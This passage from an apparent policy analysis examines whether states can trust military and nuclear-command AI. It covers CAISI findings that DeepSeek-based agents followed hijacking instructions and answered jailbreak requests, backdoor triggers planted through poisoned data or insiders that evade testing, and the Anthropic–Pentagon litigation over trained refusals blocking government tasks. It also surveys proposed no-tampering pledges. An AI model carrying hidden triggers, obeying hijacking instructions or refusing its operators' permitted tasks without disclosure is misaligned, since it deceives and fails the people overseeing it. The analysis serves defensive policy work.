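In September 2025 CAISI tested how well DeepSeek's models resisted manipulation by outsiders. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

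CAISI's later work shows that not all Chinese models have this weakness. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 hijacked it. The model also withstood automated attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test, though not as well as the closed American ones. But neither evaluation was designed to find planted triggers, and a model that resists all outside attacks can still respond to a trigger planted by whoever trained it.

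### China's questions about the H20

China has had similar suspicions about American chips. Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include location tracking. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

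Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in a "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. China published no technical evidence, but its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. By late August Nvidia had reportedly asked suppliers to pause work on it.

China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive. The American proposals still gave it some reason to be suspicious. A government can damage trust in its country's exports just by discussing how it might control them.

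### When Washington cut off access

There is better public evidence for the risk of losing access than for the risk of a planted trigger. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied.

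The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, so an allied force that depended on these models would have lost them for 18 days.

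A military that lost access to a model would at least know it, and could switch to another model or to manual work. This is closer to the example in which a compromised model is merely worthless. Losing access would be much more serious if a supplier withdrew it during a crisis to pressure its customer. A downloaded model would have kept working in either case.

### France's agreement with Mistral

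France has chosen a domestic supplier, Mistral, for much of its military AI. Its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026. The agreement lets the armed forces and several public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the three-year contract focuses on running the models on the ministry's own premises or in a private cloud.

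The bodies covered include the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. Its inclusion does not mean that French nuclear command uses Mistral's models, and neither account says it does.

Running a French company's models on French premises protects the ministry against a foreign order like the one in June. It offers less protection against planted triggers, which could still come from public training data. The company also depends on the American firm Nvidia for chips, and the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.

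### Should allies build a model together?

Several allies could share the cost of a base model and then each retrain a copy on their own secret data. Together they would have more computing power and engineers than any could afford alone. If every member held a full copy of the parameters, no member could later cut the others off from the model. Their inspectors could also check one another's work, making it harder for a disloyal engineer to escape notice.

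Allies already differ in how much they rely on the United States for their nuclear weapons. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but draws its Trident missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. British governments say they can launch without American permission, although the missiles would eventually deteriorate without American support. France builds its own submarines, warheads and missiles.

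More people could corrupt a shared model. Suppose three allies build one with a value of 0.95, and each country's staff and suppliers add an independent 2% chance of compromise. The chance that the model is compromised is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If a compromised model has a value of 0, the shared model's expected value is about 0.89, better than the home model's 0.784. If a compromised model betrays its users and has a value of −5, the shared model's expected value is only 0.60, below the home model's 0.684. Joint inspection would then have to cut the chance of compromise below about 4.5% to make the shared model the better choice.

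Even that calculation leaves out the risk that one trigger in a shared base model could disable every ally's deterrent at once. Pooling therefore looks more attractive for logistics or intelligence analysis than for systems that carry out retaliation. Allies could also share tools for screening data and testing models while keeping their nuclear models separate.

### The case against self-sufficiency

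Making every part at home, the strictest form of self-sufficiency, would be expensive, and earlier efforts to replace foreign chips show how hard it is. A small national developer might also have fewer security staff than a large foreign one, and a poorly guarded home-built model may be no safer than an imported one.

A weaker model will make more ordinary mistakes, and in a deterrent these can be as disastrous as a triggered backdoor. Suppose a foreign warning model has a 1% chance of failing by accident on the day of an attack, and a home model has a 4% chance. If the home model also has a 2% chance of compromise, its total chance of failing is about 5.9%. The foreign model would then be more reliable as long as its own chance of compromise stayed below about 5%. But accidental failures are easier to test for, so improving the home model may be easier than proving that the foreign one has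 no backdoor.

Falling behind probably matters most in cyber defence, because attackers can use the best models too. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, scores of 21% and 32%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

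A state that refused all foreign help might leave flaws in its own software for an enemy to find. It could instead let a foreign model search copies of its less secret code on a separate network, and have its own engineers write and check every repair. The foreign model might be designed to overlook a flaw, but it could not add one directly, and the state could still use its own tools to look for missed flaws.

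## Can a state trust military AI from its own companies?

The United States can avoid foreign developers without accepting a weaker model, because its own companies build the leading ones. In March 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless labelled one of those companies, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The government did not claim to have found a backdoor in Anthropic's model, Claude, and no court found that the company had planted one.

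### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history of the relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

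In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

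The Pentagon did not want a private company to limit what its forces could lawfully do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. A nuclear force that may have less than half an hour to respond to an attack could hardly depend on such a call, though the dispute was not about nuclear command.

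Officials also worried about a remark made during a military operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two designations under two laws

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The agency that looks after American warheads paused work that used Claude.

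The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to challenge them in different courts because they rested on separate statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might do the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
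| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

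### The California ruling

The evidence in California did not support Michael's first warning. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic can change the model only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The government did not dispute this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

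Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument too. She read Section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, and ruled that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Lin's order cites several signs that officials did not really fear sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Pentagon rules called for the department's intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company.

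The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which seems slow if it feared a hidden backdoor. But in February it had no other model on its classified systems, so it may have needed Claude whether or not it trusted the company. A state with a single supplier may have to keep using a model it has begun to doubt.

The ruling is less convincing on testing. Pentagon testers give each new version prompts that resemble its planned uses, and Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic introduced. The government could have cited research showing that a model with a planted trigger can pass such tests. This would have strengthened its case for caution, but the research applies equally to every other company selling the Pentagon a large model.

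### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority focused on whether the Pentagon could count on Claude to do what it was told. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that officials reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

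Anthropic had argued that the law required a finding of malice. The court disagreed, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reads the ruling as focused on whether a supplier could deny or limit a function the government needs, whatever the supplier's motive. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

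The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference between the rulings. The phrase "any person" in Section 4713 can include a friendly American company much more easily than "an adversary" in the other law can. Section 4713 also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the word "maliciously" does not clearly apply to that phrase.

The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit thought the government had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin described the military usage policy as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Anthropic can't control a model it has already delivered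 but could train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

Past refusals are weak evidence of how the military version would behave. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the case shows that a trained restriction can surprise a government user, which would be far more serious in a system that had to work during an attack.

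Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law too far. MeriTalk reports that she argued Congress meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called national security threats. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* misreports her view, saying she thought Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a risk.

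### The appeal

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Section 4713 designation in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, Law360, 2026).

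The full court had apparently not ruled on the petition by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael defended the designation again on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two in the California court's account. He was objecting to limits that Anthropic states openly, not to a hidden backdoor.

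### Hidden triggers, open restrictions and supplier control

The Pentagon had raised three problems during the dispute: Claude might contain a hidden trigger, it might refuse a task because of a restriction Anthropic had announced, or Anthropic might change the model later. Any of these could cause a weapon system to fail, but an owner needs different defences against each.

An open restriction is much easier to test for than a hidden trigger, because the owner knows which tasks to try but not which inputs would activate a trigger. If a model refused one in every 100 targeting requests, testers who gave it 300 such requests would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. They could then ask the developer to remove the restriction, use another model for that task or leave the task to people.

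A restriction is open only if the supplier discloses it. If a company signed a contract allowing every lawful use and then secretly trained its model to refuse certain strikes, it would have planted a trigger. The company might have acted for ethical reasons, but the force would still fail without warning.

Once the military runs its own fixed copy of a model, the supplier can influence only later versions, which the military can refuse to install. However, the fixed copy keeps any hidden backdoor it already has.

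### What home production removes

The United States was already buying Claude from an American company, and doing so had not settled any of these problems. The table separates two cases, one where a state buys a model from a domestic company and one where it builds the model itself.

| | Hidden trigger | Open restriction | Supplier's power to change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bought from a domestic company** | Keeps out a foreign developer, but poisoned data and disloyal insiders remain possible | Remains if the company insists on it | Remains, though domestic law may limit it |
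| **Built by the state** | Poisoned data and disloyal insiders remain possible | Removed, because the state sets the rules | Passes to the state's own officials |
| **What else would help** | Forces that can retaliate without the model | A second supplier, and tests of the restricted tasks | A fixed copy, and approval of each new version |

The Pentagon would have avoided an argument over terms of service if it had built its own model, but that would not have shown that the model was free of hidden triggers. Officials would also have gained the power to change the model, which could help an insider who wanted personal control of the force.

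A government has more legal power over a domestic company than over a foreign one, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. But that power would do little to establish trust. A government that forced a company to supply a model for uses the company considered wrong would still depend on the company's engineers to train later versions honestly. It might have more reason to worry about sabotage than if it had let the company withdraw.

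Changing suppliers might not remove that worry either. The D.C. Circuit lists OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Filing a brief is no sign that someone would sabotage a model. But if the Pentagon treats objections like Anthropic's as a security risk, it will find people who share them at its other suppliers.

Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model. A company planning sabotage would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms and avoid attention, as Crypto AG kept its customers by appearing to be an ordinary Swiss firm. The government's best reply is that strong moral objections could give a company or its staff a motive for sabotage that other suppliers lack. But punishing companies for stating their objections could encourage others to hide them, and the Pentagon would then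 be unable to plan around a restriction in advance.

The California designation would also have been a poor defence against hidden backdoors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic had put a backdoor in Claude, the model could still have written flaws into that software.

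## Could rivals agree not to tamper with each other's deterrent systems?

A state can redesign its forces, build its own models and choose its suppliers without a rival's help. It could also ask its rivals to promise not to tamper with the AI its forces use. No nuclear-armed states appear to have made such a promise, but for more than a decade experts have been proposing a similar promise not to hack nuclear command systems.

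### Three proposals

In July 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, published one of the earliest proposals for such an agreement. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) examined how much American security depended on insecure computers. Marks (2014) reported for POLITICO Pro that Danzig wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command and control. Danzig thought they should discuss restraint even if other kinds of cyber conflict between them continued or grew. Marks describes a ban on attacks but doesn't mention spying or what would happen if a country broke the ban.

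A later proposal went further on both points. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies spent four years on a joint study. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, explored a pledge by the United States and China not to intrude into the core of each other's nuclear command systems at all, even to gather intelligence. They set out four versions, starting with the most ambitious:

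- The two states agree on a general description of what is off limits, such as command posts, warning satellites and radars, weapons, and the links and power supplies that serve them.
- Each state gives the other a list of protected systems. A state that keeps its list secret has to accept that the other may enter one by mistake.
- Neither state lists anything, but both take extreme care. A state that finds an intruder in a core system tells the suspected culprit, which must leave at once or give a reassuring explanation. If it is innocent, it can help find the real intruder.
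- Any of these promises applies only in peacetime.

The study was not a joint recommendation. Chinese participants generally welcomed these restraints, while most of the Americans found them inadvisable or impractical.

The third proposal came from American, British and Russian experts whom the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, brought together between 2019 and 2021. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) calls on the United States and Russia not to intrude into each other's nuclear weapons, command systems, delivery vehicles and supply chains, in peacetime or in periods of tension. The commitment would cover spying as well as attack. Neither state would help anyone else to intrude, and only an official with the authority to order nuclear use could approve a cyber operation that might disrupt a nuclear deterrent.

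A side that suspected a breach would use a hotline, ideally within hours, to find out whether it faced an attack or a technical failure. The proposal also asks both governments to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, except possibly for those that severely damage nuclear command.

### How the wording would have to change for AI

A ban on intrusions into nuclear command systems would miss the most likely ways of planting a trigger. A rival could put poisoned text on a public website or use an agent at a civilian AI company without ever entering a command system. NTI comes closer to covering these routes, listing altered machine-learning applications among the dangers and putting any "known supplier of nuclear deterrence capabilities" off limits. But a company may train a base model years before a military adopts it, when nobody yet knows the company as a nuclear supplier.

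A pledge about triggers would have to ban the act of planting them, wherever it takes place. Each state might promise not to put hidden behaviour into any model, training data or update that it has reason to expect the other's nuclear forces to use. The table compares the earlier proposals with what such a pledge would need to add.

| Route for a trigger | Do the earlier proposals cover it? | What a new pledge would add |
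|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text on public websites | No | A ban on poisoning public data to reach the other side's forces |
| An agent at an AI developer | Only under NTI's version, and only at a known nuclear supplier | Protection for any developer whose model the forces might use |
| An open-weight model from the rival's own developers | Not clearly, because the rival breaks into nothing | A promise not to release models with hidden triggers |
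| A trigger planted before the pledge | No | A promise to disclose it, or at least never to use it |

The remedy for a breach would also have to differ from the remedy for a network intrusion, where the intruder can leave when asked. A rival can't remove poisoned data from a model already trained on it. It could only tell the owner what the trigger was so that the owner could retrain or replace the model, and the owner might still wonder whether the rival had planted another backdoor.

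It would also be risky for rivals to exchange lists of the AI models in their nuclear forces, because each list would reveal which developers to infiltrate. A general description would be safer.

A pledge that covers only peacetime might work better for triggers than for hacking, because a rival has to plant most triggers long before a war, while hackers can start breaking into networks once it begins. The pledge would still need to forbid the use of existing triggers in wartime, when a state would be least inclined to keep its word.

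### Spying and sabotage start the same way

The later proposals ban spying as well as attacks mainly because it is hard to tell a spy from a saboteur, a problem the Council on Foreign Relations has also described. But banning spying makes the proposals much harder to accept.

Experts disagree about how much a state would lose by giving up this kind of spying. NTI thinks the information would probably not be decisive and that neither Washington nor Moscow would suffer much without it. Levite and colleagues consider it highly valuable, especially any sign that an enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Their view fits better with the American experts' reluctance. Such spying can also calm a crisis if it shows that the enemy is not preparing to attack.

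An AI pledge could avoid part of this problem by banning changes to a rival's models and training data without banning their theft. If a model's owner then caught a spy at the developer, a fingerprint check could show whether anyone had altered the approved model, but not whether the spy had poisoned it during training.

### Nobody can see compliance

NTI concedes that verifying any of its measures with high confidence "may be very difficult, or even impossible". Triggers make verification harder, because an owner can't establish that its own model is free of them, let alone that its rival has kept a promise. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. For example, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range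 missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI researchers have no equivalent instrument that they all accept.

False accusations would also be a problem. An ordinary model error can look like sabotage, and a third state could plant a trigger and leave clues that pointed to someone else. Levite and colleagues found that American and Chinese experts both regarded third parties as extremely destabilising, and proposed that each government control hackers who work from its territory, under its direction or with its tools. The American experts liked this idea, but the Chinese experts doubted it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

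*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes considerable obstacles to a full treaty. States don't yet know how much they would gain or lose from AI in nuclear command, and it is unclear whether rules should apply to the technology or to particular uses of it. For now, the study suggests smaller steps, such as promises to keep AI out of certain weapons, shared safety standards, training for officials and better crisis communications.

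### Shared systems and unequal rivals

Nuclear and conventional forces share many systems, so a pledge not to tamper with deterrent systems needs a boundary that both sides can recognise. For hacking, NTI suggests defining which systems are nuclear, conventional or both. That boundary could become almost meaningless if both kinds of force use the same base model. If one model sorts supply orders and helps to interpret missile warnings, a ban on tampering with it also protects the supply orders. A state could even give its conventional model a small nuclear task so that the ban covers it. Its rival would probably refuse such a ban, since sabotaging an enemy's logistics is an ordinary aim in war.

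A mutual ban would also require the stronger side to give up more. Chinese participants in the Carnegie study thought the United States could penetrate their command systems, and doubted that China could penetrate American systems as effectively. China would therefore have given up little by agreeing to a ban. The American experts assumed that China would start any conflict, and did not want to lose a way of limiting China's ability to escalate. They also doubted that China would keep its promise.

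States that want to stop missiles by hacking them have a further reason to refuse such an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* points out that an attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate the missile systems in advance. A pledge not to tamper in peacetime would rule out that preparation and remove much of the secret advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

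### Why a state might hold back anyway

A state has some selfish reasons for restraint. A rival that fears losing control of its nuclear forces may predelegate launch authority, as several vulnerable teams planned to do in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues. Chinese experts in the Carnegie study said that American restraint would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert level. Both effects would benefit the United States.

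A state can gain some of these benefits without a treaty. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, urge Washington and Beijing to act without waiting for each other. Among other steps, Levite and colleagues recommend requiring senior leaders to review any cyber operation that might affect nuclear command and consider what would happen if the target discovered it. A government could apply the same rule to poisoning training data. It could keep the rule secret, but then the rule would not reassure anyone else.

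A public pledge could also discourage tampering by increasing what a state would lose if caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trigger would be worth 100 units to a state in a war, that it would work half the time, and that there is a 2% chance of war while the trigger is in place. The trigger's expected value is then 1 unit. If discovery would lead to a loss of 20 units from retaliation and reduced trust, planting the trigger would do the state more harm than good on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. If breaking a public pledge increased that loss to 50 units, the threshold would fall to 2%.

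A pledge could therefore discourage some tampering even if nobody could verify it. Owners might learn of a trigger from a defector or a spy rather than by scanning, as the Warsaw Pact learned of Canopy Wing from its spies. But the pledge would become weaker as relations worsened. If the chance of war rose to 10%, the trigger would be worth 5 units, and the state would accept up to a 10% chance of discovery even after making the pledge.

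An unverified promise may also do little to reassure a state that suspects tampering. It could still prevent some crises, because a state that kept its promise would plant no backdoors for its rival to discover.

### The satellite pledges of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable promise in May 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, each agreed not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly its spy satellites. Each needed these to check that the other was obeying the limits on missiles. The two governments also set up a joint commission to consider complaints, including any about unintended interference. They repeated the pledge in later treaties, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

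An early scare shows why the pledge was practical. In 1975 American satellites detected intense infrared light from Soviet territory, and some people speculated that the Soviets were trying to blind the satellites with lasers. American analysts concluded that the light came from large fires along broken gas pipelines. The United States noticed the problem when it happened, could locate the source and found an innocent physical cause.

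An owner may notice nothing for years after a rival plants a backdoor trigger in its system. A state that blinded satellites in peacetime also risked losing treaties it valued. That risk is less of a deterrent to using a trigger, because a state that does so has probably already decided to fight.

A September 1971 agreement may be a better precedent for AI. It requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither has to prove who was responsible. Rivals could extend this duty to suspicious behaviour by an AI model used for missile warning, though a state that reported such behaviour would be admitting doubts about its own deterrent.

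Even simple cooperation on missile warning can fail. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. According to NTI, disputes over taxes, legal liability and American missile defence stalled it, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

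*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues instead that the threat of sabotage could discourage states from racing to build powerful AI. They worry that a state might build AI capable enough to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it. They expect rivals to prevent this by sabotaging the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training and perhaps eventually with physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none gains much by racing ahead. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

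Fujimoto and Benz class this approach as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. The label seems generous, since the approach rests on threats and would not require the rivals to agree on anything.

Critics doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI project would be stable. A state can detect a missile launch, but it may not know how close a rival's project is to a dangerous level, so it could attack too early or too late. The developer might restart from a saved copy of the model or spread its training across several sites. A government whose data centres were attacked might also treat the attack as the start of a war.

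Even if threatening a rival's AI project did work, that would not justify sabotaging its nuclear deterrent. A state that threatens an AI project wants its rival to know about the threat, and a rival whose training run fails still has its missiles. A backdoor trigger in a nuclear force is useful only while it stays secret, so it can't deter anyone beforehand. If the state that owns the force discovers the trigger, it has reason to fear that its rival is preparing to disarm it.

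Rivals could in principle tolerate sabotage that visibly slows an AI project and ban sabotage that leaves hidden behaviour in a finished model. The two are hard to separate when the target is a base model in training that will later serve nuclear forces, because an agent with enough access to ruin the training run might also be able to plant a backdoor. A developer that caught an agent disrupting the run could not be sure that the agent had not also planted one.

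### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI and nuclear weapons at the highest level, but not tampering. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This limits what each state delegates to its own machines but does not restrict tampering with the other's. If a falsified picture of an attack led a president to use nuclear weapons, a human would still have made the decision.

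In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. Neither account, as she quotes it, mentions tampering, though a diplomat might stretch the Chinese statement that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" to cover it. She notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

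The governments have not said which incidents the channel will cover, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts gave the American broadcaster VOA different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to cover autonomous AI agents that break into websites in either country. He said both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, included deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

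A planted trigger doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, because it is an attack on AI and may cause no incident until a war. An owner that found one could still use the channel to ask the other government for an explanation before raising its alert level, much as the Carnegie study's notification procedure would require.

After Trump and Xi met again in China in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. As Bessent described it, the understanding is broader than the one from 2024 because it covers all military decisions, but it too concerns the role of people and does not cover the integrity of the models that advise them. Planting a trigger in a rival's warning model would not violate any of the three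 agreements.
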